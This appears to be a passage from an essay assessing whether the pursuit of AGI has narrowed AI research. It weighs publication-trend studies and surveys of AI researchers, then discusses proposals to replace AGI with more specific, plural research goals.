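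Klinger and colleagues give reasons why research might narrow, but they don't mention AGI as a cause. One reason is the feedback Hooker described in her account of the hardware lottery. Another is that a researcher who keeps an unpopular alternative alive gets little of the benefit if it later proves useful to everyone, so most researchers work on the popular method. These incentives apply to an advertising company as much as to an AGI lab. The study compares companies with other organisations, but does not separate companies that pursue AGI from those that don't.

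A more recent study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers 2.5 million papers in five disciplines. It compares pairs of papers on a scale from 0, for papers with exactly the same mix of words, to 1, for papers with no words in common. Physics and mathematics papers were about as varied in 2025 as in 2015, while computer science papers became steadily more alike. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the change in computer science to researchers concentrating on deep learning and generative AI.

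The timing does not fit well with the AGI goal as the main cause. The decline in computer science had begun by 2015, when few researchers were openly pursuing AGI, and it slowed slightly after 2021, just before ChatGPT made AGI a common topic. Part of the decline may come from the growth of AI within computer science. If AI papers resemble each other more than they resemble papers on databases or networks, the average distance between papers will fall as AI's share grows, even if AI research stays as varied as before.

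The change in research on language was much more sudden. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 5 papers on large language models at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, in 2022, and 447 in 2025. *LLLMs* (2025) uses a broader definition and finds that more than 75 percent of ACL papers involved large language models by late 2024. Other parts of AI changed less. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) puts the share in 2024 at over 60 percent at language conferences, but only about 20 percent at machine learning conferences.

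When one topic's share of research grows, work on other topics doesn't have to shrink. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), research on language technology grew from about 975 papers in 2015 to more than 8,700 in 2025. If 75 percent of the 2025 papers concerned large language models, about 2,200 did not, which is more than twice the field's total output in 2015. Many researchers who study language models are critical of them, and *LLLMs* finds that about a third of papers on these models now address their limitations.

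This sudden change is the best evidence that the goal of AGI has affected academic research. The goal was one reason OpenAI built GPT-3, which led to ChatGPT, and researchers then turned to the technology that had become so widely used. But they had good reasons to do so even if they didn't believe in AGI. The models outperformed older methods, were easy to obtain and raised many new questions. Whether the change distorted research depends on the value of the work researchers would have done instead, which counts of papers cannot measure.

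### What researchers said in 2024 and 2025

AAAI's survey is the most often cited evidence that researchers themselves do not want to pursue AGI. It accompanied a study that 24 experienced researchers carried out between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20 percent of them students. Some 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and 53 percent were from North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning, for instance, and 31 percent chose AI with a physical body. The percentages on AGI therefore probably reflect the views of respondents with a particular interest in the subject, not of all 475.

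Of those who answered, 77 percent gave priority to designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23 percent to "the direct pursuit of AGI". Salvaggio cites this result to support his view that AGI distracts from better goals. But respondents had to choose between compatible aims. An AGI lab would say it also wants an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and someone could put that balance first without thinking that AGI harms research. The Decoder reported that 70 percent opposed halting AGI research until researchers had fully worked out how to make AGI safe and controllable.

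The result is also a problem for the critics, because if only 23 percent of these researchers put AGI first, it was hardly the research community's guiding goal. The critics could reply that most respondents were academics, and that the companies that did put AGI first had most of the computing power.

On a separate question, 76 percent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. They answered before most of the progress of the past two years. Expectations that existing methods would soon stall were wrong. The best models have since gone from solving almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to solving nearly all of them, and from completing short programming tasks to completing work that would take a person many hours.

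It is harder to say whether the 76 percent were wrong about AGI. Much of the progress came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which AI labs were already using when the survey appeared. Respondents who counted this method as a current approach underestimated what scaling could do, while those who meant only larger pretrained models are easier to excuse. People still disagree about whether the newest models are AGI, as Gary Marcus and Greg Brockman did over Astra. Stanford HAI (2026) concluded that AI's capabilities were advancing quickly, but people's ability to measure and manage them was not keeping up.

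In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a much larger survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). The survey didn't define AGI, but 51 percent of respondents agreed that it was inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and the rest did neither. This is consistent with AAAI's result, because a person can think that AGI will come eventually but that larger versions of current models won't be enough. Most respondents also agreed that the technology industry has too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

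Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely than others to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Hype was the greatest worry for 10 percent of those who did not think AGI was inevitable and 2 percent of those who did. O'Donovan and colleagues caution that such differences do not establish a cause. Believing in AGI might make people want to hurry, or enthusiasm about AI might lead people to both views. The survey's response rate was 7.6 percent, so it may also have attracted people with strong opinions.

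### More specific goals, and more of them

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific terms, so that others can judge whether the goals are worthwhile. They also recommend that the field support many goals and many ways of reaching them, and divide its computing power more evenly among them. Finally, they recommend that more disciplines and communities, including users, people who label data, and others whom the research will affect, help choose the goals.

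They also consider keeping AGI as a goal but defining it better. They credit *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, with avoiding some of the traps by separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. They admit that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the rest. They would still drop the goal because they think that a single unifying aim conflicts with having many specific ones, that AGI has too many cultural associations for careful definitions to prevent hype, and that people who pursue it often lose sight of human needs.

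The objection about hype is hard to answer with a better definition of AGI, because journalists and investors will go on using the term as they like. The claim that pursuing AGI conflicts with variety in research is less convincing, since LeCun, Sutskever and Silver have roughly the same goal but are trying different methods. A field with many goals could also include AGI, provided that AGI did not take nearly all the money and computing power.

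Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field does want one overall goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is even less specific than AGI, and OpenAI has always said that it wants AGI to benefit humanity. Blili-Hamelin's group would reply that researchers already have good methods for checking whether a technology meets the needs of a particular group. A hospital, for example, can find out whether a system helps its patients without deciding whether the system is AGI.

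Companies own most of the computing power and can ignore these recommendations, but public funders have more reason to follow them. The United States has begun giving academics access to large computers through its National AI Research Resource, though Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard equal access as a distant hope.
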